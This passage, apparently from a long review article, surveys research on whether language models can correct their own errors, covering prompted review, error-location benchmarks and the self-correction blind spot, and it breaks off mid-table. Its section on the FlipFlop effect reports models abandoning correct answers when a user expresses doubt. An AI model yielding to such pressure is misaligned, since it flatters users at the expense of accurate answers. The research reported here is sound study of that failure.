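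The case for temperature is weaker. If a model gives "correct" a probability of 0.8, it will return the opposite verdict one time in five at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. GPT-3.5 got worse at reviewing as the temperature rose, but GPT-4 was largely unaffected. Liu and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 gave its reasons first. Temperature also can't explain the losses of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 in the original study, because Huang and colleagues ran both at temperature 0.

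The positive result is also small. The average gain with the neutral prompt was between 0.6 and 1.1 points, and it took three calls to the model instead of one. GPT-3.5 gained 0.3 points on GSM8K, whereas in Huang and colleagues' test an earlier version of the model gained 5.8 points from a majority vote over three answers.

One of Liu and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that a review can raise accuracy merely by making up for reasoning the model could have done at the start. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without explaining its reasoning, a review that gave reasons before the verdict raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92%.

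### Where checking is easier than answering

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompts alone. They identify reliable feedback as the bottleneck, because models can usually improve an answer when they have it but have trouble producing it themselves.

The exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues compare checking in such tasks to using a reliable outside tool, since the check settles whether the answer is right.

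Correction also works with reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program. According to the survey, using that result only for revision is a fair test, because a model can't run a program before writing it. But a search engine could have helped with the first answer too, so if researchers allow searches only during revision, part of the improvement comes from the search engine rather than from correction. Finally, the survey reports that correction works after large-scale training in correction, often on more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

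### Yielding to a challenge

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may have found an error, or it may be deferring to the person who challenged it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, provide data that help separate the two. They gave ten models seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies, and then had a simulated user question each answer. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. Laban and colleagues call this the FlipFlop effect.

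Laban and colleagues had a simulated user challenge models' answers, using five wordings of the challenge. The user challenged both right and wrong answers, so a challenge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the model is absolutely certain | 21.4% | 30.6% | 7.2 points |
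| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | 8.1 points |
| User claims a PhD and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | 17.9 points |
| User cites a teacher who disagrees | 52.2% | 64.2% | 22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | 22.9 points |

Adding "I don't think so" roughly doubled the number of changed answers. Those words gave the models no new evidence about the task, so the best explanation for the increase is that the models yielded to pressure. A better sign of error detection is the gap between how often models changed wrong answers and how often they changed right ones. Models changed wrong answers more often under every wording, but the gap stayed between 9 and 15 percentage points while the overall rate of change more than doubled, so pressure did not make the models much better at choosing which answers to change.

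GPT-4 was among the steadiest models, changing 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy. It began at 88%, with more than seven right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it had to fix wrong answers at more than seven times the rate it spoiled right ones. Some of its changes to wrong answers will also have been to another wrong option. The median first answer in the experiment was only ten words long, so the models usually had little written reasoning to re-examine.

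Reasoning models vary widely in how often they give up right answers under the same kind of pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine of them factual multiple-choice questions and challenged each right answer eight times. Some challenges were just "Are you sure?", while others suggested a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.1 gave up 33 of its 578 right answers at least once (6%), DeepSeek-R1 260 of 643 (40%) and Claude 4.5 347 of 664 (52%). Eight of the nine were steadier than GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning, on a score that penalises early changes most heavily. Claude 4.5 was the exception, although it had the highest initial accuracy. Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so their experiment can't show whether these models would have corrected wrong ones.

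*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) also found large differences between four recent models on 200 reasoning and maths questions, and initial accuracy alone did not explain the differences.

Models sometimes change an answer without finding an error in it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that under repeated pressure, a reasoning model's chain of thought can still reach the right conclusion while its final answer changes to a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3 models, and the researchers used another language model to judge what each chain had concluded.

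### Prompted review in newer models

Huang and colleagues' result no longer holds as a general rule. In tests from 2025 and 2026, asking a model to review its answer raised accuracy more often than it lowered it, but the gains for strong reasoning models were small except where answers were easy to check.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest retest, and its results are mixed. It applied the 2023 methods to a range of models, with about 100 questions from each of seven tests. Averaged over models, the review prompts of Kim and colleagues raised accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K but lowered it by 3.7 points on CommonSenseQA and 5.3 on programming. Self-Refine did better, raising accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on harder maths. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without outside tools and raised it by 3.4 with them.

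Self-Refine's largest gain, 22 points on the graduate-level science test GPQA, is hard to trust. The models' first answers scored only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The first prompt or the researchers' method of extracting answers was probably faulty, and revision may mostly have fixed that problem. Tie and colleagues report only marginal gains for the models they class as reasoning models.

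In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed reasoning models only their previous answer, without the chain of thought that produced it, and asked them to answer again. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 79.7% to 82.0% on a mathematics competition and from 74.0% to 74.8% on GPQA. Averaged over four tests, all five models improved, by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

Starting again would bring no average gain on its own, so the previous answer must have helped. The model may have found an error in it, or it may have solved the problem again and, if the two answers differed, weighed them against each other. The prompt didn't ask for a critique, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

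In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, using tasks they chose because review seemed likely to help. One was satisfiability (SAT), where the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The other tasks included BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The table gives results for two of the five model groups tested, with spoiling and repair rates calculated from the paper's counts. The BBEH rows cover questions without answer options.

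| Test and model | First answer | After review | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 24% | 14% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 0.5% | 9% |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

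The SAT results support Kamoi and colleagues' point about checking. All five models improved significantly and changed few right answers to wrong ones. Within BBEH, review also tended to help more on problems whose answers were easier to verify, although Stav and colleagues relied on two language models to rate how easy each answer was to verify.

Gemini 3 Pro's result on BBEH differs most clearly from the 2023 results. The model corrected only 9% of its wrong answers, but it changed so few right answers to wrong ones that its accuracy still rose. It most likely corrected so few because reasoning models learn during training to catch many of their errors before they answer.

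The HLE results are much less encouraging. Both scores in the table rose, but neither gain was statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers. Its score could still rise because, at 11% accuracy, the repair rate has to be only about an eighth of the spoiling rate. In the word game Codenames, Haiku did worse after review, replacing its first clue in about 99% of turns.

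Huang and colleagues' objection about computation still stands, because Stav and colleagues leave voting to future work and Tian and colleagues report no comparison with it. In Tian and colleagues' tests, a second round with the reasoning model QwQ-32B raised average accuracy by 1.4 points and used nearly three-quarters as many tokens as the first.

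## Finding the wrong step and repairing it

When a model reviews a whole answer and makes it worse, the result doesn't show whether it failed to find the mistake or failed to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They first asked models to find the first mistake in a chain of thought. Then they told the models where the mistake was and measured how often the models reached the right answer from there.

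### BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 chains of thought from PaLM 2, a Google model, in the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. The chains came from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic with several operations, and completing a sequence of brackets. PaLM 2 did badly on all five, and people can easily agree on what counts as a mistake in them. For each task except the brackets, the researchers picked 255 chains with wrong answers and 45 with right ones.

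At least three people read each of these chains and stopped at the first wrong step, since a later step may be wrong only because it relies on an earlier one. They had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.979 on every task, where 1 is complete agreement). A program marked the bracket chains.

A chain of reasoning can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step dropped "hypochlorite", but its final answer listed all four words in the right order. On the logical deduction task, at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from chains with a marked mistake.

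An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step with the mistake or correctly reported that there was none. With its best prompt, GPT-4 was correct on 52.9% of the chains and GPT-4-Turbo on 48.3%. PaLM 2 scored only 24.7% on its own chains, Gemini Pro 16.1% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 14.8%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo read each chain as a whole, it scored 11.3% on word sorting and 2.0% on logical deduction, exactly the scores that always answering "no mistake" would get.

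Judging one step at a time raised GPT-4's score from 39.8% to 52.9%. It also makes false alarms more likely, because the checker has more chances to reject a correct step. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps will reject 40% of correct ten-step chains. Reasoning before each verdict raised GPT-4's score on shuffled objects from 65% to 91% but lowered its score on logical deduction from 68% to 10%.

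### Going back to the marked step

For the repair experiment, Tyen and colleagues used PaLM 2 on its own chains:

1. PaLM 2 writes a chain of thought at temperature 0.
2. The researchers look up the first wrong step in the dataset. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. Software removes that step and everything after it.
4. PaLM 2 writes the missing step again at temperature 1, up to eight times, and the software picks a version that differs from the original.
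5. PaLM 2 continues from the new step to a final answer, again at temperature 0.

As a baseline, they also ran the procedure from randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, marked step | Wrong answers repaired, random step | Right answers spoiled, marked step | Right answers spoiled, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
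| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location multiplied the repair rate by 1.7 to 3.5. But "can correct" in the paper's title is generous, because 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong after one attempt, even with the error marked perfectly. The prompt also never stated that PaLM 2 had made a mistake. Samanta and colleagues call the gains "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities needed to solve the problem in the first place.

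The spoiled answers came from chains that contained a mistake but still reached the right answer, like the word-sorting example. The spoiling rates are rough, since 6.7% on shuffled objects is just 3 answers out of 45. Using those rates, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model that starts at 50% accuracy on shuffled objects would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%.

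In practice, a system has to find the mistake without the dataset's labels. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying accuracy, which gave a wrong location whenever they missed the right one. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers repaired exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once the error-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. On three of the five tasks, this happened even when the locations were random. The 60% to 70% threshold is only a rough guide, because comparing the two shares directly amounts to assuming that half of the answers are right to begin with. A model that starts with more right answers would need a better error-finder.

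They then trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, each time training it on four tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat the larger, prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, calls this "a very promising result", though the accuracy was still well below the paper's own threshold.

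### ProcessBench and harder proofs

Models have become much better at locating mistakes since then, at least in mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the earliest wrong step with the help of reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30%.

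One problem is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is wrong because the sign should change. This gives 28° instead of 152°. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, found the faulty step by testing the rule on 30°.

ProcessBench scores a model by F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often it identifies the exact first mistake in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. A model that accepts every solution therefore scores zero. The table gives both accuracies for GSM8K and for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, and the average F1 over all four parts of the test.

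| Model | GSM8K: mistakes located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: mistakes located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ and OpenAI's o1-mini, did best, but QwQ needed majority voting over eight responses. With a single response at temperature 0, its scores imply an average F1 of only about 49. The o1-mini result is for a single response.

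Small models without long reasoning are still poor at locating mistakes. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B located about half of the mistakes in ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions and a third of those in its Omni-MATH solutions. Guessing from position alone would find about a fifth.

Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues also found mistakes in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Checking only the final answers would miss all of these mistakes. A system that passes intermediate reasoning to later model calls may therefore pass on faulty steps even when the final answer is correct.

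ProcessBench is now fairly easy for the best models, partly because weaker models wrote its solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from recent mathematics competitions. Most problems call for an open-ended answer such as a proof. Human experts marked every step, and a step counted as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The scores below, from October 2025, use the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench.

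| Model | Judging whether the whole solution is correct | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| o4-mini | 81.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

GPT-4.1 is the only one of these models that isn't a reasoning model. Pandit and colleagues report that weak models mark nearly every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 for naming the first wrong step in their test.

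The reasoning models were much better at detecting that a proof was wrong than at finding its first error. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5 and 33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some gap is inevitable, because a model that flags a different step still gets credit for rejecting the proof, but gaps this large mean the models often missed the first error in proofs they rejected.

Locating errors is also difficult outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (March 2026) tests models on records of AI agents using software tools. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking judged 72.8% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in only 59.6% of cases. Reasoning did not always improve results, as GPT-5.2's chat version clearly beat its reasoning version on the two sets of longer conversations.

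### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

In these tests, models mostly look for mistakes in other models' work. Samanta and colleagues, mainly at Meta, studied whether a model can locate its own mistake, given the information that its answer is wrong. They published the study in February 2026 and revised it that December. The revised results cover eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense.

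Their method, Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), has the model write one short step at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. An oracle label then shows whether the final answer is right. If it is wrong, the model rereads its numbered steps, names the first faulty one and starts again from that point, as PaLM 2 did from the marked step. The cycle repeats until the answer is right, the model finds no faulty step or the attempts run out.

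With the oracle, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It corrected 34% more of the wrong answers than a version that joined the same initial steps into continuous text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage. Part of this advantage may arise because giving a step's number is easier than quoting text exactly. If a model misquoted its own text, the software couldn't find the passage and restarted the solution.

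To measure how well the models located their mistakes, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini read the same solutions. If the three disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them named as the reference. All three named the same step 51% of the time and were within one step of each other 74% of the time. Their labels are a much weaker standard than human annotation, and one of the three, GPT-4.1, did badly on *Hard2Verify*, although the problems in it were harder.

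By this standard, the models cut their solutions at or before the first mistake 60% to 80% of the time when the steps were numbered, and 30% to 45% of the time when the solutions were continuous text. Larger models were more precise, while smaller ones tended to choose too late a step. Cutting in the right place made a successful repair two to four times as likely, but the average difference was only about five percentage points, so most single attempts must have failed even when they started from correct steps.

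As in the earlier experiments with oracle labels, the overall gains are larger than they would be in practice. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work through structured resampling rather than genuine self-correction.

### Where the bottleneck lies

Detecting errors was the bottleneck for the open models in the Meta study. When the models judged their own answers, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong ones but also a third of the right ones. The procedure then corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the initially right ones. At those rates, only a model with initial accuracy below about 36% would improve. Taking nine verdicts and acting only if all nine agreed reduced the spoiling rate to 6.0%, but also the correction rate to 3.5%.

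Samanta and colleagues used a simple rule to limit the harm from mistaken revisions. The system returns to its first answer if the model labels that answer wrong but can't find a faulty step, or if it runs out of attempts. With this rule, the system corrected more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones in nearly every round. The method also beat Self-Refine and a method based on verification questions for every model except the smallest Llama. The rule prevents many of the models' false alarms from changing the answer, but it doesn't make the models better at noticing mistakes.

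The 2023 models had trouble both noticing errors and locating them. On BIG-Bench Mistake, predicting that an answer was wrong whenever GPT-4 found a mistake in the reasoning worked little better than assuming that every answer was wrong. The models were better at repairing errors than at either of these, although PaLM 2 still failed to correct most wrong answers in one attempt.

For strong reasoning models, locating the exact mistake is now harder than noticing that there is one. This may matter less for repair than the scores suggest, because *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* give no credit for naming a step just before the first mistake, even though discarding the solution from that step onward would still remove the mistake. Neither test measures how often these models would reach the right answer after redoing a solution from a well-chosen step.

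## The same error in the model's own text and in a user's message

The tests of error location mostly asked models to find mistakes made by people or other models. A model may treat its own mistakes differently. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when researchers asked about them in a new session, but the researchers also changed the question. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) kept the question and the error the same and changed only whether the error appeared in the model's own text or in a user's message.

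### One error in two places

The simplest item asks for 1 + 1. In one version, Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In the other, that sentence follows the question in the user's message. Neither version asks the model to check anything. In the printed example, the model adds nothing when the error is in its own reply, but when the error is in the user's message, it replies that 3 is wrong and the answer is 2.

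A model that corrects the user's error evidently knows enough to correct the same error in its own text. Tsui calls the failure to do so the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer. A model that scores 80% with errors in the user's message and 20% with errors in its own text has a blind spot rate of 75%. The rate is negative if the model does better with its own text, and Tsui sets it to zero if the model corrects nothing in the user's message. Because the rate is a ratio, it can be high even for a model that rarely corrects users. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18% with errors in the user's message and 2% with errors in its own text, which gives a rate of 89%.

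The test has three levels of difficulty:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school problems. GPT-4.1 added one mistake to the reasoning, such as a misread question, a bad plan or a slip in arithmetic.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had actually produced.

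In the main results for the two harder sets, the inserted text stops before the final answer, so the model still has to give one.

### The blind spot and the word "Wait"

Across 14 open models without long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui then added "Wait" after the error in the model's text, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, with no further training. The table gives average accuracy.

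| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's text | Same, plus "Wait" | Same, plus "But" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did better than most of the open models but had the same weakness. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own text. Its blind spot averaged about 41% across the three sets.

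"Wait" lets the models use their ability to correct errors, but it is also a strong hint that there is an error. Every item contains one, so a model that always changed course after "Wait" would do well. Tsui measured the repair rate but not the spoiling rate. A similar hint, "Are you sure?", made the models in Laban and colleagues' experiment abandon a quarter of their right answers. Even with "Wait", the models Tsui tested failed on half of the hardest problems.

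### Too few examples of correction

Tsui's explanation is that instruction-tuning examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, because the people who write or rate them prefer polished answers. A model trained on these examples learns to continue its own text as if it were correct.

To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" at the start of sentences in eight public training sets. In the five ordinary sets, at least three-quarters of the responses had none of these words. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median response had 30 in one set and 170 in the other. These counts overstate the contrast, because reasoning texts are much longer and "But" often introduces something other than a correction. s1K-1.1, a third set written by a reasoning model, had a median of zero.

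A comparison between trained models is better evidence for Tsui's explanation. Tsui also used PaLM 2's wrong chains of thought from *BIG-Bench Mistake*. On the task of tracking swapped objects, Llama-3.3-70B scored 93% when the error was in the user's message and 13% when it was in the model's own text. A Llama model of the same size, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 97% and 95%. The fine-tuned model's blind spot was larger on logical deduction, at 23%, but half that of Llama-3.3-70B. These results support Tsui's explanation but don't isolate the cause, because the fine-tuning changed more than the number of corrections the model had seen.

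In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations (the numbers computed inside the network) associated with whether text belongs to the user or the model. Shifting the activations along this direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC with errors in its own text from 2% to 31%, while a random shift of equal size raised it only to 3%. The conversational role therefore has a causal effect of its own, though accuracy remained well below the 65% the model scored when the error was in the user's message.

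### Reasoning models on the same test

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. The table compares their average accuracy with that of related models without long reasoning, across the three sets with the error in the model's own text.

| Model without long reasoning | Accuracy | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
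| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% | 88.4% | 84.3% (reasoning mode on) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 79.1% | 89.4% (reasoning mode on) |

The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because they compare the same network with reasoning on and off, so Qwen3-32B's failures with reasoning off can't be due to missing knowledge. The reasoning models often generated the hint themselves. When QwQ-32B corrected an error in GSM8K-SC, its first word was "Wait" 73% of the time. Tsui attributes this to reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, which a model can still reach after making and undoing a mistake. This test is narrower than disturbing a long reasoning trace partway through and checking whether the model recovers.

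### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a network. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state at step *t*, a list of numbers written *h*ₜ. The matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over *T* steps gives *F*, which describes how a disturbance at the beginning of the text affects the state at the end.

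The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *F*, which are the factors by which *F* stretches vectors whose direction it preserves. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem states that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1, meaning that some disturbance never dies out. A second theorem states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

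where κ is the size of the disturbance the word causes, divided by the sum of that size and the size of the state.

Both theorems assume that the matrices *J*ₜ are bounded, that *F* has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth function of that state and the earlier tokens. The last assumption doesn't describe a standard transformer, where the additive updates run from layer to layer within one token, and each token draws on earlier ones through attention.

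The proof of the main theorem has further problems. It treats an error in the user's message as a fixed token and an error in the model's text as a disturbance to the state, but in Tsui's test both are fixed tokens. It also assumes that the model can't detect a growing disturbance, though a larger disturbance might be easier to detect. Finally, a spectral radius below 1 doesn't guarantee that a disturbance shrinks in one pass. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long.

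The proof of the second theorem derives that κ must be below the threshold, but then concludes that κ must be above it. The theorem also fails for models with a blind spot, where it is needed. By the first theorem, these are exactly the models with ρ ≥ 1, and for them the threshold is zero or negative, which the paper calls "vacuous". The paper accounts for the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but by the first theorem, a model with that value has no blind spot.

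The reported measurements fit the main theorem's prediction. Two ordinary text models had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64% and 62%, while two reasoning models had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 10% and 7%. But any quantity that differs between ordinary and reasoning models would separate these two pairs. The paper also gives the four models' average blind spot before any intervention as 64.5%, but their rates average 36%, and 64.5% is Tsui's average for 14 models. Tsui's explanation based on training data has much better support.

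### Inserted errors and natural ones

Tsui acknowledges that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make. A model would hardly ever write that 1 + 1 is 3, for example. The model may also stop without correcting the error because "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, whereas an error in the user's message still needs a response. Several models often returned nothing, which Tsui counted as a failure.

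This probably explains much of the result on the trivial questions, where Qwen3-14B corrected about one error in 286 and Llama-4-Scout corrected 98%. It is a weaker explanation for the harder sets, where the model still had an answer to give and the average blind spot was larger. All the words Tsui added signal a change of direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having to continue from the effect of the hint. The distinction matters little to a user, since a model that follows the format still leaves the error uncorrected.

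There is some evidence that a model can detect an error without mentioning it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, researchers at Google DeepMind recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations just after it answered trivia questions, before asking it to check its answers. They could largely predict from these activations which wrong answers it would later reject. Gemma still endorsed 68% of its wrong answers when asked. It was better at judging answers it hadn't written, particularly implausible ones. This difference may not be due to authorship, because any wrong answer a model gives is one it finds plausible.

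Tsui's check on natural errors suggests that this plausibility matters a lot. When three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received their own real mistakes in the user's message, they reached the right answer only 4% to 11% of the time. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had corrected 90% of the inserted GSM8K-SC errors in the same position. Harder problems explain part of the gap, but leaving out the Olympiad-level ones raised the scores on mathematical solutions only to between 10% and 13%. These small models couldn't correct most natural errors in either position, so the 64.5% figure can't be read as the share of a model's real mistakes that it would correct if they were moved to the user's message.

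Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap even when inserted and natural errors looked alike. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to multiplication and small Sudoku problems. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. On Sudoku, the trained Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but 8% of natural errors, which came from a version trained only on correct solutions. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original error.

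For multiplication, the inserted errors included exact copies of at least 95% of a sample of natural ones, so the type of error can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to context, because natural errors occur where the preceding text makes them likely for the model. Their result also limits Tsui's explanation. Examples of correction can help, as the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning suggests, but adding artificial mistakes to correct solutions was not enough.

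A model may correctly suspect which of its answers are wrong and still be unable to fix them. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers on one multiple-choice test 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but did not reliably improve. Even with an oracle guiding the revision, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 17% of their wrong answers, while random guessing among the remaining options would have corrected a third.

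### Giving a model its own work as someone else's

The blind spot suggests a simple remedy: pasting a model's work into a new session as if someone else had written it. This should help with slips that the model can recognise. It is unlikely to help much with errors that come from false information the model has learned, because a new session doesn't change what the model has learned.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a fresh session, using 30 programs, tutorials and scripts it had written, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were planted errors with the share of planted errors found. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Song excluded one run with unverifiable records,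 and including it would have made the difference significant. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%. Even in the fresh session, Claude found only 27% of the planted errors.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged the correctness of real code less accurately in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one. However, moving the work does not remove all bias. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept an argument more readily when a user presents it as a rebuttal than when they compare it side by side with their original answer. Models may therefore defer somewhat to a wrong answer presented as the user's own view. They may also favour their own writing style, even in a new session. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of recent models ranked their own medical conversations higher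 than outside judges did, although Claude Opus was harsher on its own conversations.

A different model is a more promising reviewer because it may not accept the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 items. Two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from combining the two.

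## A running sum kept over many turns

*Self-Correction Bench* plants one error in a model's text and examines the reply. Over a long task, a model can accumulate dozens of its own errors in its context. Besides leaving it with a wrong result, these may make its later steps less accurate. Sinha and colleagues built a deliberately simple task to measure this effect.

The model gets a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one or more of the words, and the model adds their values to a running sum and replies with the new total. Because the dictionary stays in the context and the user picks the words, the model only has to look up numbers and add them, without outside knowledge or a plan.

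### Scoring the step and the total

The table shows three turns with values from the paper's prompt and an invented slip in the second.

| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's total | Is the update correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
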